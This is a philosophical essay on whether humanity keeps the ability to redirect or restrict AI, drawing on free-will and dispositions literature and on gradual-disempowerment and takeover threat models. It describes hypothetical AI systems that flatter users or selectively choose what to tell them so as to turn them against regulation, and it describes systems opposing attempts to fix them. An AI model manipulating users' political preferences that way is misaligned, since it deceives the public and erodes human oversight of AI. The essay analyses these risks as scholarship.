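Smith, Vihvelin and Fara were writing about free will, and applying their view to AI is a further step. Humanity's competence to redirect AI includes voters' ability to follow an argument, legislators' ability to draft and pass laws, and engineers' ability to shut down a data centre. Suppose AI fills public debate with material so persuasive that no proposal to slow AI down ever wins a majority. On the dispositional view, all three groups may be as competent as before.

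Relying on AI for advice need not reduce that competence either. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares such reliance to electing representatives. Citizens who delegate lawmaking keep their agency as long as they can still understand, criticise and replace the people they elect, with the help of courts, journalism, education and an opposition.

If AI masks the ability, the remedy is to remove the mask. Governments could keep AI systems out of political campaigning, or make sure that officials also get advice from people who don't use them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that AI systems offer citizens several options instead of one recommendation, that their help be optional, and that they add enough friction to make people engage with a question. Such measures could work quickly because people still have the ability. Rebuilding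 a lost ability is much slower, because a state that no longer employs anyone who understands AI models has to train or recruit such people before it can inspect any company.

The diagnosis also affects how long a government can safely wait to act. Delay does little harm to people's competence if AI only masks it and someone will be able to remove the mask later. But if each year of reliance on AI erodes that competence, less of it will remain when the government acts.

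Whether the ability survives also affects blame. By Smith's distinction, officials who can judge the risks of AI are responsible if they fail to do so. Officials who have lost that capacity are not responsible for the failure, though they may be responsible for allowing the loss. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that a mask can excuse people when it actually interferes with what they do, but a mere standby such as Black does not interfere.

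The comparison with packing has a weak point, because someone else unpacks the glass. If AI prevents people from agreeing on any restriction, it may also prevent them from agreeing to keep AI out of politics, which is itself a restriction. They would then need help from someone outside its influence, such as a court or another country.

Partial masking leaves more room for hope. Turyn points out that masks come in degrees. Thin bubble wrap protects a glass less reliably than thick wrap does, and a thinly wrapped glass may chip where a bare one would shatter. Similarly, AI influence strong enough to defeat a general slowdown might not defeat a narrow ban on AI-written political messages, and that ban would weaken the influence before the next attempt.

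### When a masked ability becomes a lost one

Fara describes a wooden barrel nailed to the floor of a restaurant. Being nailed down is "a way of life" for this barrel, so he thinks it has lost its disposition to roll. Whittle replies that the barrel considered apart from the nails is still disposed to roll, like other barrels and unlike bricks. On her view, the barrel together with its nails lacks the disposition.

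The formula helps explain Fara's verdict. As an obstacle becomes normal, it appears in more of the relevant situations, so m rises towards 1 and the success rate falls towards s₁. Whittle imagines a Jones who has Black's device in his head permanently, programmed with every decision Black wants him to make. By coincidence, Jones always makes those decisions himself. Whittle argues that, by Fara's standard, this Jones has lost the ability to do otherwise, even though the device has never done anything.

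By the same standard, AI could take away humanity's ability to redirect it without making anyone less competent. If AI systems come to write most of the news, advise most officials and draft most laws, it will be odd to judge what humans can do by how they would manage without those systems. Humans could lose the ability gradually, rather than on a particular day.

On Smith and Vihvelin's view, the nails make no difference however long they stay, because they are not part of the barrel. The barrel loses its disposition to roll only when it changes internally, for instance by rotting until it can no longer roll. For people, the equivalent of rot is losing a skill through disuse. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when they have to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)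 argues that the same is happening with AI agents, and cites studies linking sustained use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. A parliament might replace members whose judgment had declined in this way, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* raises the possibility of a wider decline, in which citizens who let language models form their opinions become less able to reason independently.

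Some lost skills are easy to recover. *AI as Teammate* (2026) says that deskilling in medical training is in principle straightforward to remedy, because learners can resume the practice that AI displaced. The loss is also relatively easy to notice, because people do worse in assessments they used to pass. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that some users may never develop the basic skills, and they have no earlier practice to resume. This suggests that the ability of an institution such as a regulator to work without AI can survive disuse for roughly as long as enough of its staff remember how to do the work and can teach the others, and that it has to be rebuilt from the beginning after they retire.

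A government that mistakes a lost ability for a masked one may discover the mistake at a bad time. According to *AI Debris* (2026), organisations often believe that human capabilities will return naturally when they remove an AI system. They may instead find that they lack skilled staff and the unwritten knowledge the job requires, and that people have lost confidence in human decisions.

An obstacle can also become part of the agent. Cohen and Handfield suggest that a disposition cannot survive an intrinsic fink or mask, one that belongs to the object itself. If a glass's own material became extremely tough the instant anything struck it, they think it would be more natural to say that the glass isn't fragile. They apply the idea to Frankfurt's willing addict, who takes drugs so gladly and regularly that her craving never has to force her. If the addiction is part of her, it has destroyed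 her ability to abstain, yet she seems as responsible for taking drugs as Laertes is for the stabbing. If Smith replied that she keeps the ability, he would have to say the same of an addict who struggles in vain against an addiction she hates, even though most people would excuse her.

Cohen and Handfield's premise is controversial. Ashwell (2010) argues that intrinsic finks and masks are possible, and Ming-Yuan Hsiao defends Smith, arguing that Cohen and Handfield's criticism is not conclusive. If Cohen and Handfield are right, though, it matters whether AI's influence is inside or outside a person. A system that filters the news is outside its readers, and someone could switch it off, but a reader's habit of trusting the system's judgment over their own is part of the reader and may remain after the system is gone.

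Fara adds that a thing has a disposition only if its trigger can occur. On his view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it. Vetter and Jaster find this implausible, since the ball's bounciness seems to depend on the rubber, not the nail. But if Fara is right, AI can mask humanity's ability to redirect it only while people can still try to redirect it.

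## The view that an ability is empty when the choice itself is out of reach

Fara's condition, that a disposition's trigger must be able to occur, resembles an objection that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised against the conditional analysis in the 1960s. They argued that someone who would succeed at an act if they chose it may still be unable to choose it. Whittle gives the example of a man in a coma. It may be true that he would walk if he chose to, but she thinks this ability is hollow unless he is also able to choose. By the same reasoning, it could be true that humans would stop AI if they chose to, but this ability would be hollow if they were unable to choose to. Anyone who says that humans can still redirect AI would also have to show that humans can come to choose to do so.

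### The red sugar balls

In Lehrer's example of 1968, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, someone offers a man a bowl of sweets that includes small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken one. But he does not choose to, and as things are he is "utterly unable to touch one". Later writers call him Larry. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, names the argument the Chisholm-Lehrer objection. It has the following steps:

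1. If Larry chose to take a red sugar ball, he would take one.
2. Larry can take one only if he can choose to take one.
3. Larry cannot choose to take one.
4. So Larry cannot take one (from 2 and 3).
5. If the conditional analysis were correct, Larry could take one (from 1).
6. So the conditional analysis is incorrect.

The argument doesn't depend on determinism, so people on opposite sides of the free will debate can accept it. They only need to agree that a psychological barrier can remove an ability as completely as a physical one.

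A defender of the analysis might accept the second premise and explain "can choose" in the same way as "can take". Larry can choose a sugar ball, on this account, if and only if he would choose one if he tried to:

Can(S, choose A) ⟺ (Try(S, choose A) □→ S chooses A).

But this conditional may also be true of Larry. Perhaps he would choose a sugar ball if he tried to choose one, but he can't bring himself to try. The defender then has to explain "can try to choose" with another conditional, and so on without end.

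Political institutions can produce a similar series of conditionals. A parliament would restrict AI if it passed a bill, it would pass the bill if its leaders scheduled a vote, and they would schedule a vote if enough members asked for one. All three could be true in a country where AI has so shaped the members' opinions that none of them can come to want a vote.

Vihvelin tries to stop the regress by denying the second premise, holding that someone can be able to do something without being able to choose to do it. People usually have both abilities, but an animal or a young child may be able to do many things while having little ability to choose whether to do them. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, points out that the regress can also be stopped because coming to want something is often not an action, so the power to come to want it need not be a further ability to act. Neither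 answer helps Larry, who still lacks the power to come to want the thing in question. Clarke adds that if an agent must try one thing or another in order to do something, and she cannot try any of them, it hardly seems up to her whether she does it.

People who feel no aversion to doing something can still be unable to try it. Clarke imagines a medieval knight who is as clever and agile as his fellows but cannot look for an iPhone, because he has no idea what that is and so cannot want or intend to look for one. The lack of iPhones nearby would stop him from finding one, but it does not stop him from looking. Citizens who have only known public services run by AI might likewise be unable to choose an alternative because they have no idea of one. Their problem would be much easier to solve than Larry's, since someone could describe the alternative to them.

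### Who would be doing the choosing?

The first premise is less secure than it looks. On the standard account, "if Larry chose a sugar ball, he would take one" is true if he takes one in the most similar situation in which he chooses to. Kearl and Wallace, who call the phobic person Mary, say that in that situation something has relieved her of her phobia. The man in the coma is a clearer case, because a man who is trying to walk is awake. In both examples, the conditional is true because the person in the imagined situation doesn't have the obstacle.

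Because Larry has a phobia, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, are not completely convinced that he would take a sweet if he tried. If the most similar situation in which he tries is one where he still has the phobia but somehow reaches for the bowl, he might well recoil at the last moment.

The same doubt applies to "if humans chose to stop AI, they would succeed". The situation most like ours in which people make that choice may be one where AI has much less influence over what they read and whom they trust. The conditional would then describe what a less influenced public would achieve, which is poor evidence about what the actual public can do. It would still be useful to officials who are designing an enforcement system and need to know whether it would work. If the influence instead remains after the decision, it may weaken the public's resolve, and the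 conditional may be false.

### Repairs to the analysis

Chisholm himself proposed a repair in 1967, suggesting that something is directly in a person's power if undertaking some act would bring it about and no cause at the time is sufficient to ensure that they do not undertake that act. Kittle thinks this is far too weak. In his example, there is a 0.01 percent chance at one o'clock that someone will ring Kasumi at 1:05 to say she has won a car in a draw she didn't know she had entered. If the call came, she would only have to confirm her details to claim the car. No cause rules this out, but before the phone rings it is not in her power to claim the car at 1:06. Similarly, a small chance that governments will agree on stopping AI does not give them the ability to agree on it.

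Donald Davidson thought the mistake was to put an action such as choosing in the "if" clause, since one can always ask whether the agent is able to do it. His 1973 version used beliefs and desires instead, so that a person can do something intentionally if they would do it whenever they had desires and beliefs that gave them reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Larry still satisfies this condition. He would eat a red sweet if he wanted one and believed that reaching out would get him one, but his aversion makes him incapable of wanting one.

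Albritton proposes limiting the analysis to non-psychological ability, so Larry still counts as having that kind of ability. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know whether AI could prevent people from choosing, because that question is about their psychology.

The refined version of the analysis, which requires a "practically available" action, is more promising. Mandelkern and colleagues say that an action is typically practically available to someone who could reasonably conclude in favour of doing it, given the goal in question. In their example, John tells Ann that he is not able to come to dinner because he is going to a film. He would get there if he tried, but he has decided against it, so dinner is not among the options people are considering. Ann can make it an option again by telling him to skip the film. Larry's phobia may be so severe that nobody can consider the possibility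 that he might try to take a sweet. Taking one is then not practically available to him, and the analysis correctly implies that he can't.

A minister who claims they can't regulate AI because the government has promised the industry light regulation is in John's position. Campaigners can answer as Ann does. If the minister were in Larry's position, pointing out the option to regulate would make no difference.

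Knowledge also affects which actions are available. Mandelkern and his co-authors imagine Lizzie in a fast-falling plane, facing a hundred buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. She can press any of them, but the crew would rightly blame her for saying she could turn on the autopilot, because she does not know which button does it. Likewise, a government may have the legal power to take the one measure that would contain a dangerous AI system without knowing which measure that is.

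Kittle, like Kearl and Wallace, objects to this version using examples of people who do not know about their own phobias. In Kearl and Wallace's example, a well-meaning therapist has misled Mari into thinking that red sweets bother her no more than anyone else. She could reasonably conclude that she should take one, but when the bowl arrives she cannot even try. Mari is a better model than Larry for what people fear from AI, because someone whose opinions an AI system has shaped may not be aware of any obstacle.

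Mandelkern and colleagues also allow a reading on which all the relevant facts count, including those the person doesn't know. Kearl and Wallace agree that this reading gives the right answer about Mari, but their general complaint about such analyses still applies, because it takes for granted what she is able to try. Kittle poses a dilemma. If the added condition fails to capture what it is to be able to try, cases such as Larry's will be a problem again. If it succeeds, it is already an account of ability, because these analyses treat trying as the same thing as acting, and the conditional is no longer needed.

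Lewis took another approach in notes published in 2020, after his death. Kearl and Wallace explain it in terms of basic actions, which a person performs without having to do anything else, such as raising an arm. A person is able to do something if some basic action would amount to doing it and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action even if things were a little different. Larry's phobia is an obstacle because it would still stop him if the bowl were blue or the day were Tuesday.

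Lewis also counted some preferences as obstacles, if the considerations against an action are overwhelming rather than finely balanced. A parliament that rejected AI restrictions by two votes would therefore face no obstacle of this kind, since a better speech might have changed the result. If no speech, scandal or change of leader would have changed it, the members' preferences might be an obstacle. But a parliament with overwhelmingly good reasons to reject the restrictions would be just as hard to persuade, so a firm preference does not by itself show that anyone has interfered with the members' judgment.

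### Separate conditions for acting and choosing

Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, gives separate accounts of the ability to act and the ability to choose. He treats choosing as forming an intention. In simplified form, an agent is able to do A if:

- doing A is in the agent's repertoire, meaning that it is one of the things the agent has the general ability to do;
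- if the agent intended to do A, they would do it because of that intention;
- the agent is able to intend to do A.

The agent is able to intend to do A if:

- intending to do A is in the agent's repertoire;
- across a pattern of similar situations in which the agent has reason to do A, they intend to do it for that reason.

The last condition avoids the regress because it refers to reasons, and people do not choose what reasons they have. Schlosser thinks this is right, since a sensible person responds to reasons rather than controlling them. The person's responses also have to be consistent. For example, a voter who would reject a candidate for taking bribes from three companies should also reject one who took bribes from four.

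Schlosser's account does not imply that Larry can take a sugar ball or that the man in the coma can walk, because neither has the necessary intention in his repertoire. It therefore handles Lehrer's case better than Davidson's or Albritton's proposal does. It also handles Mari's case, since her beliefs about herself do not change her repertoire. But the repertoire conditions exclude these cases without the conditionals, and Schlosser assumes that the person cannot form the intention. He answers the objection by accepting its main point, that someone who would succeed if they chose to act may still be unable to choose.

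On Schlosser's account, choosing to redirect AI requires people to respond to reasons. If a serious AI accident would lead most legislators to support restrictions, and a worse one would lead them to support stricter restrictions, that would be a sign that they can still choose restrictions. If they would find a new excuse for AI after every accident, however bad, it would matter little that a law would work if they passed it.

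### Obstacles that are not up to the agent

The new dispositionalists face a related objection about people who can choose to act but would fail if they tried. In 2009 Randolph Clarke granted that a person's competence can survive a fink or mask. But suppose something would stop me from doing a thing if I tried, and I have no say over whether it is there or whether it would stop me. Clarke concludes that "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). As with Jaster's objection, dispositionalists can reply that the general ability survives, but they would be giving up the specific ability.

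Clarke's conditions may apply to one generation but not the next. Voters who let AI companies pay for political campaigns may still have the power to end the practice, so for now the obstacle is partly up to them. Their grandchildren, who had no say in the matter, may inherit the obstacle along with habits of mind that make it hard to remove.

Whittle similarly argues that what she calls a global ability, roughly a general one, can survive the loss of the local, or specific, ability, and that the local ability is often the one that matters. In one of her examples, Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and has to watch a child drown in a lake. His global ability to swim has no bearing on whether anyone should blame him.

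Dispositionalists reply that Ben's ropes are holding him back, whereas Frankfurt's standby intervener does nothing. Whittle answers that inactive things can also affect what people are able to do. She describes an otherwise ordinary oven whose "on" switch triggers a built-in self-destruct mechanism. The oven cannot heat food, even though nobody ever switches it on and the mechanism never operates. By this reasoning, a parliament could lack the ability to regulate AI because of a system that would defeat the attempt, even if that system never acts.

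Whittle also asks why the new dispositionalists count the intervener as masking an ability but a phobia as removing one. Fara suggests that an obstacle removes an ability when it has become permanent. But a phobia might last only a week, as long as an intervener's device stays in someone's head, and the sufferer would still seem unable to hold a spider during that week. The cases can't be distinguished by saying that the phobia is inside the person either, since putting the device in could alter the person's brain. Whittle thinks her opponents have not given the account they need of what it is to be able to decide.

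### How AI could put the choice out of reach

Lehrer's example concerns one man and one kind of sweet, so applying it to humanity requires an explanation of how a whole society could lose the ability to choose. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early one in *What failure looks like* (2019), more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. He predicted that machine learning would make people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, and that these goals would drift away from what people care about. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than the number of crimes. For a while people really would get richer, and well-informed people would disagree about whether things were going well. Eventually human reasoning could no longer compete with systematic manipulation,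 and large-scale attempts to fix the problem would meet opposition from the systems themselves.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve human interests at all. Their answer is partly that people control them openly, by voting and by deciding what to buy, and partly that these institutions have always needed human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second kind of influence because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. If AI takes over most of the work, both kinds become weaker.

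People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. A strike would have little effect on a company with few human employees. A state that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity, and one that used AI for policing and administration would have less to fear from officials who refused an order.

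Culture has also depended on people, because only people could invent ideas and pass them on. If AI systems write much of what people read, recommend the rest and keep people company, ideas may spread even if they do people no good. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. For example, changes in culture affect what voters demand. They conclude that humanity could lose its influence in a way that is effectively irreversible.

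Much of this argument is about the execution step. Strikers and voters who fail to move a government have made their choice, and it has no effect. The argument about culture is the part that concerns the choosing step, because it suggests how people might stop wanting to redirect AI in the first place. The two kinds of loss compound. Suppose that the chance of a decision to redirect AI falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, and the chance that such a decision would work falls from 90 percent to 40 percent. The overall chance of redirection then falls from 18 percent to 2 percent. (These figures are invented.)

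Kulveit and his co-authors describe pressures that would make the choice less likely and less effective. They don't claim that people would become incapable of choosing, as Larry is. Anyone who uses their work to argue that humans could not choose to stop AI needs the further premise that these pressures would become as strong as a phobia. Evidence about how far AI changes people's opinions today can only partly support that premise.

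### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that people don't need jobs to have economic power, since they could own the AI companies and live on the profits. Kulveit and his co-authors can answer that owners depend on states to protect their property, and that they expect states, like other institutions, to drift away from human interests. Most people also own very little, so if only a few shareholders kept their power, most humans would have lost control even though humanity as a whole had not.

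Another criticism is that AI systems that do what their users want could warn people about the process and help them organise against it. But such a system may also advise a company to replace its staff before its competitors do, and the competitors' systems may give the same advice. The result could be something none of the companies' owners wanted. The criticism still has some force, because these systems could also help rivals negotiate and monitor an agreement to hold back. Its strength depends on whether people use the systems to coordinate as readily as they use them to compete.

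History gives the critics some support. Machines replaced much human labour in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while many countries extended the vote. The usual reply is that factories, offices and armies still needed people, whereas AI could replace them in both mental and physical work. States funded by oil revenue are a closer comparison. Many of them are less accountable to their citizens than states that rely on taxes, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions a society has before AI becomes dominant may matter a great deal.

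Critics may also argue that people would notice, since mass unemployment is hard to miss and voters who lose their jobs tend to get angry. This is probably the best reason to expect people to resist while resistance can still work. But people can notice a loss without choosing to reverse its cause. Voters might demand generous payments for people who lose their jobs to AI and leave AI itself alone. They would then depend on governments that no longer needed their labour.

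Larry is averse to red sweets, not to therapists, so he may be able to choose treatment now and eat a sugar ball next year. Some measures that Kulveit and his co-authors recommend could work the same way. They want researchers to track how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics, and they suggest that governments reserve some decisions for humans. A public that couldn't bring itself to stop AI might still be able to choose these measures, unless AI had turned the public against them too.

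## The view that changed preferences are a change of mind, not a loss of ability

A public that turns against restricting AI may have changed its mind rather than developed anything like Larry's phobia. Suppose a voter wants her government to halt the construction of data centres. Over the next few years, an AI system helps her doctor find a tumour early, another teaches her son algebra, and she hears some good arguments that a halt would do more harm than good. She no longer wants a halt, but she is still able to support one, just as someone who gives up meat is still able to eat a steak.

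On this view, if people come to prefer the course that AI is on, and would still endorse that preference after thinking about where it came from, AI has taken nothing from them. They can still redirect AI but don't want to.

### Where preferences come from

Everyone forms preferences under the influence of parents, schools, newspapers and friends. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people often have no settled preference until something prompts them to form one. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the odds were identical. People also often come to value an option more highly after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. An AI system that answers questions and suggests options will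 therefore affect its users' preferences whatever its designers intend, and Kanwal and Tran think it unrealistic to aim for one that doesn't.

They also think some influence is desirable. Schools try to make children care about fairness, and health campaigns try to make smokers want to stop. In their earlier research, students' preferences about their education rested partly on mistaken popular theories, and changed when someone corrected the mistakes. If influence as such does not remove an ability, anyone who says AI's influence does has to explain how it differs from a teacher's.

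AI may inevitably affect public opinion about regulation, but no company has to tune its system to produce a particular opinion. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, examines a similar argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about nudges, which change people's behaviour without changing their options, such as enrolling staff in a pension plan but letting them opt out. Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus replies that every city has a layout, but many old cities grew up without a planner. He adds that researchers have found it hard to produce large, systematic framing effects, so wording makes little difference to many choices.

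### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) uses the fox to question whether we can judge how just an arrangement is by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox doesn't want the grapes, but he thinks they are sour only because he expects never to have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him.

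Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. If people lose interest in restricting AI because they have concluded that nobody can, their contentment is like the fox's. One example may be the lab employee who casually told Teslo that nobody can now stop superintelligence, although his tone alone does not show how he came to feel that way.

Adaptation can look very much like learning. In his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, which shares its title with the book, Elster considers a farm labourer who does not want to move to the city but prefers city life once he is there. Going back to the farm would be enough to undo the change if he had merely grown used to the city, but not if he had learned what it is like. A similar check could work for AI. If a new treaty suddenly made strict limits feasible, people who had only resigned themselves to AI would probably start wanting limits again, while people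 who had learned something in its favour would not. Elster allows for exceptions, since an addiction can be irreversible without anyone having learned anything.

He also proposes, tentatively, a sign of adaptation that shows up in the preferences themselves. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options, and let P₁ and P₂ stand for "strictly preferred to" when each set is available. If the preferences are autonomous, there should be no x and y such that

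x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

In Elster's example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once there he would rather be a guard. Losing his freedom gave him no reason to reverse that ranking. Suppose people rank a halt first, licensing second and voluntary promises by companies third, and a halt then becomes impossible. If they come to prefer voluntary promises to licensing, the loss of the halt gave them no reason to do so. The reversal is a reason to look for the cause, but it does not prove that their preferences adapted to the loss, because they may have learned that licensing works badly.

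Adaptation often makes people happier, which makes it harder to object to. Elster imagines that the Industrial Revolution gave people new wants faster than the means to satisfy them, leaving people less satisfied overall. He denies that this would have made it a change for the worse, because people had also stopped being resigned to what little they had. He treats unsatisfied wants as some evidence of autonomy, since someone who wants many things they can't have has evidently not adjusted their wants to what they can get. By this reasoning, a public that resents AI it cannot control may be in a better condition than one that has stopped minding.

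But adapting a preference does not in itself remove an ability. Elster says in a footnote that adaptive preferences reduce welfare and freedom but not power, because someone with the power to get what she wants has it however she came to want it. The fox could not reach the grapes even when he wanted them. A defender of the change-of-mind view can therefore accept Elster's account of the fox and still hold that a public able to restrict AI keeps that ability when it no longer cares to use it.

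### Two doors

Isaiah Berlin objected to the idea that people are free as long as they can do what they want. If that were so, he wrote in a passage that Elster quotes, "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them". Philip Pettit (2011) developed the point in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*. An example with two doors illustrates his argument.

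Anna wants to go to the library, but its door is locked. The only other door in the room is open and leads to a garden. Suppose she is free to choose between the doors if and only if the one she prefers is open. She is then unfree, but she would become free if someone unlocked the library, or if she came to prefer the garden while the library stayed locked. Berlin and Pettit both find the second result absurd. They conclude that Anna is free to choose between the doors only if both are open, including the one she doesn't want.

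Pettit then adds a doorkeeper who has the key and can use it as he likes. Anna flatters him until he unlocks the library. Both doors are now open, so on Berlin's account she is free. Pettit argues that calling her free repeats the original mistake, because flattering the doorkeeper can't make her free any more than changing her wishes can. He could lock the door again tomorrow. For Pettit, she is free only if nobody has that kind of power over the doors.

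Suppose one door is AI's present course and the other is redirection. If no government can enforce restrictions any longer, the second door is locked, and coming to like the present course does not make people any freer or more able to leave it. A careless version of the change-of-mind view, which says that humans have all the control they need as long as AI develops in a way they like, is therefore wrong.

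If restrictions would still work, though, Berlin's argument supports the view. People don't gain an option by ceasing to want it, and by the same reasoning they don't lose one that way either. People who prefer the present course would then still have the option of restricting AI as well as the option of continuing.

Pettit's doorkeeper would matter if, say, a government ran its tax and benefit systems on one company's models, and the company could withdraw them whenever it liked. The company might tolerate regulation for now because it gets on well with the ministers. The government could then redirect the AI, but only with the permission of the company it wanted to regulate.

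Elster disagrees with Berlin about people who deliberately change their own wishes. He thinks someone who consciously learns to want only what she can get, as the Stoics advised, has some claim to be called free, whereas the fox has none. The dispute matters less for ability, because a Stoic who no longer wants to enter a locked library still can't enter it.

Even if the library door is open, Anna might be unable under hypnosis to form the desire to go there, which would put her in Larry's position. A person who has merely changed her mind still responds to reasons, as Schlosser's account of choosing requires. If that were true of Anna, she would head for the library if the garden caught fire. Whether people influenced by AI can still respond to reasons depends largely on how it influences them.

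### Four tests of influence

Many people's first thought is to ask whether someone would object to an influence if she knew about it. John Christman turned this into a historical test in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its conditions. In simplified form, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
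- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A pianist may love being able to play and still hate the methods her teacher used. She would have resisted the process, so she fails this test, although few people would deny that her love of the piano is her own. In Christman's 2009 version, which Quante quotes in *Autonomous by default* (2012), the test is whether she would feel alienated from the result after sustained reflection on its history, meaning that she could not accept it as part of her life story. The pianist passes this version because she could accept her love of the piano in that way.

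Another test is whether the influence worked through reasons, meaning relevant considerations that the person could assess. Flattery and repetition fail this test. Reversibility is a further test, but two kinds are easy to confuse. It is a bad sign if the preference disappears when the situation that produced it ends, which is Elster's check, but a good sign if the person can still revise the preference when she meets a good argument.

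The remaining test is whether the influencer gains. Koralus quotes Sunstein, who rules out nudges with illicit ends, such as helping powerful private groups. Elster quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggests that getting others to have the desires you want them to have may be "the supreme exercise of power".

The users of three hypothetical AI systems all become less keen on regulating AI. The first system is a tutor that gives sound arguments on both sides. The second is an assistant that its maker has tuned to keep people using it for as long as possible. It flatters its users and agrees with them, and they grow too fond of it to want limits on it. The third steers its users away from regulating it by choosing what to tell them.

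| Test | Tutor | Engagement assistant | Steering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would users accept the influence if they knew how it worked? | Almost certainly | Some would | Few would |
| Did it work through reasons? | Yes | Mostly not | Partly, if what it tells them is true |
| Can users still revise the preference? | Yes | Usually, unless they have become dependent on it | Only if they hear other views |
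| Does the influencer gain from the change? | Possibly | Yes, though it was after their time | Yes |

### Where the tests disagree

The tutor does well on every test except possibly the last. If an AI company runs the tutor, and students come away with doubts about regulation, the company gains. But gain alone does not make an influence illegitimate, since a doctor also earns money by persuading patients to have operations they need.

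The fact that someone benefits from a change in preferences is also weak evidence that they caused it. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, denies that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content with little. The subjects' contentment suits the rulers, but it arises because constant frustration is painful for the subjects. AI companies could similarly profit from public resignation without having produced it. However, Veyne was writing about the ancient world. A company with millions of users could test thousands of messages on different groups and keep the ones that worked, which no ancient ruler could do, so deliberate steering is more plausible in its case.

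Whether the steering system passes the reasons test depends on the details of the test. Suppose the system tells users only true stories about regulations that failed. Each story is a reason of a sort, and users can check it. Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate. Each story might meet that standard even if the selection gave users a false idea of how often regulation fails. A stricter reasons test would have to cover what the system leaves out. Christman's test catches this case more easily, because most users would object to the selection if they learned about it. Even that test has gaps, since people who already opposed regulation might be pleased to learn about the selection.

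A user of the engagement assistant may know exactly how it keeps her attention, approve of it, and still be unable to give it up. Like Frankfurt's willing addict, she endorses a desire that she could not resist if she tried. Her attachment may be her own by Christman's test, but her approval doesn't show that she could choose to restrict the assistant. Conversely, a user might resent the assistant and be able to vote to ban it.

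The tests most relevant to the claim that humans could still redirect AI are therefore whether the influence went through reasons and whether people can still revise the result, because both bear directly on people's ability to choose. Endorsement matters more to whether AI has wronged them, and gain is mainly a reason to investigate. None of the tests reliably measures how strong an influence is. A thoroughly dishonest influence can be weak and leave almost everyone able to choose, so persuasion experiments are needed to show how far opinions move. Derk Pereboom's stories about neuroscientists who manipulate a man's deliberation also suggest that an influence can be harmful even if it works through reasoning.

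### When reflection relies on AI

Suppose a user asks her assistant whether it has changed her opinion of AI regulation. It gives her a thoughtful answer, she thinks it over with its help for an hour, and she decides that her opinion is her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that accounts like Christman's do not count endorsement given under conditions that effectively prevent all reflection. Her assistant did not prevent reflection, and she probably reflected for longer than she would have alone. But it also selected most of the considerations she reflected on, and if it has a slant, her endorsement may only reproduce that slant.

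Kanwal and Tran's formal version of endorsement makes the difficulty easy to see. Let τ be the whole course of a person's dealings with an AI system, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end of it. They require that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied she would be with τ, judged by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction they would allow. If the system has shaped those final preferences, it can meet this requirement by making her like what it did to her. On this measure, completely successful manipulation would get a perfect score.

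Endorsement is only one of five limits that Kanwal and Tran propose. Another caps the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. In an invented example, support for regulation would have stayed at 60 on a 100-point scale, but a system lowers it by one point a month. After thirty months it has fallen to 30 and everyone may be content with their views, but the system would have broken a ten-point limit in the eleventh month. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap at every moment, which protects better against slow steering.

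The baseline is hard to establish. Someone who avoids AI systems still has friends who use them and reads journalists who do, so her opinions do not show what people would think without AI. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open and acknowledge that it involves value judgments. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention can protect preferences that deserve to change, such as those formed by addiction or discrimination.

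AI could help people reflect without telling them what to conclude. Koralus recommends Socratic systems, which ask good questions and support open-ended inquiry, as an alternative to what he calls "autocomplete for life". Such a system would still have to select which questions to ask. Users could compare it with systems from other makers, but if regulation would hurt all the makers, their systems might all omit the same questions, so a useful second opinion would have to come from someone with no stake in the answer.

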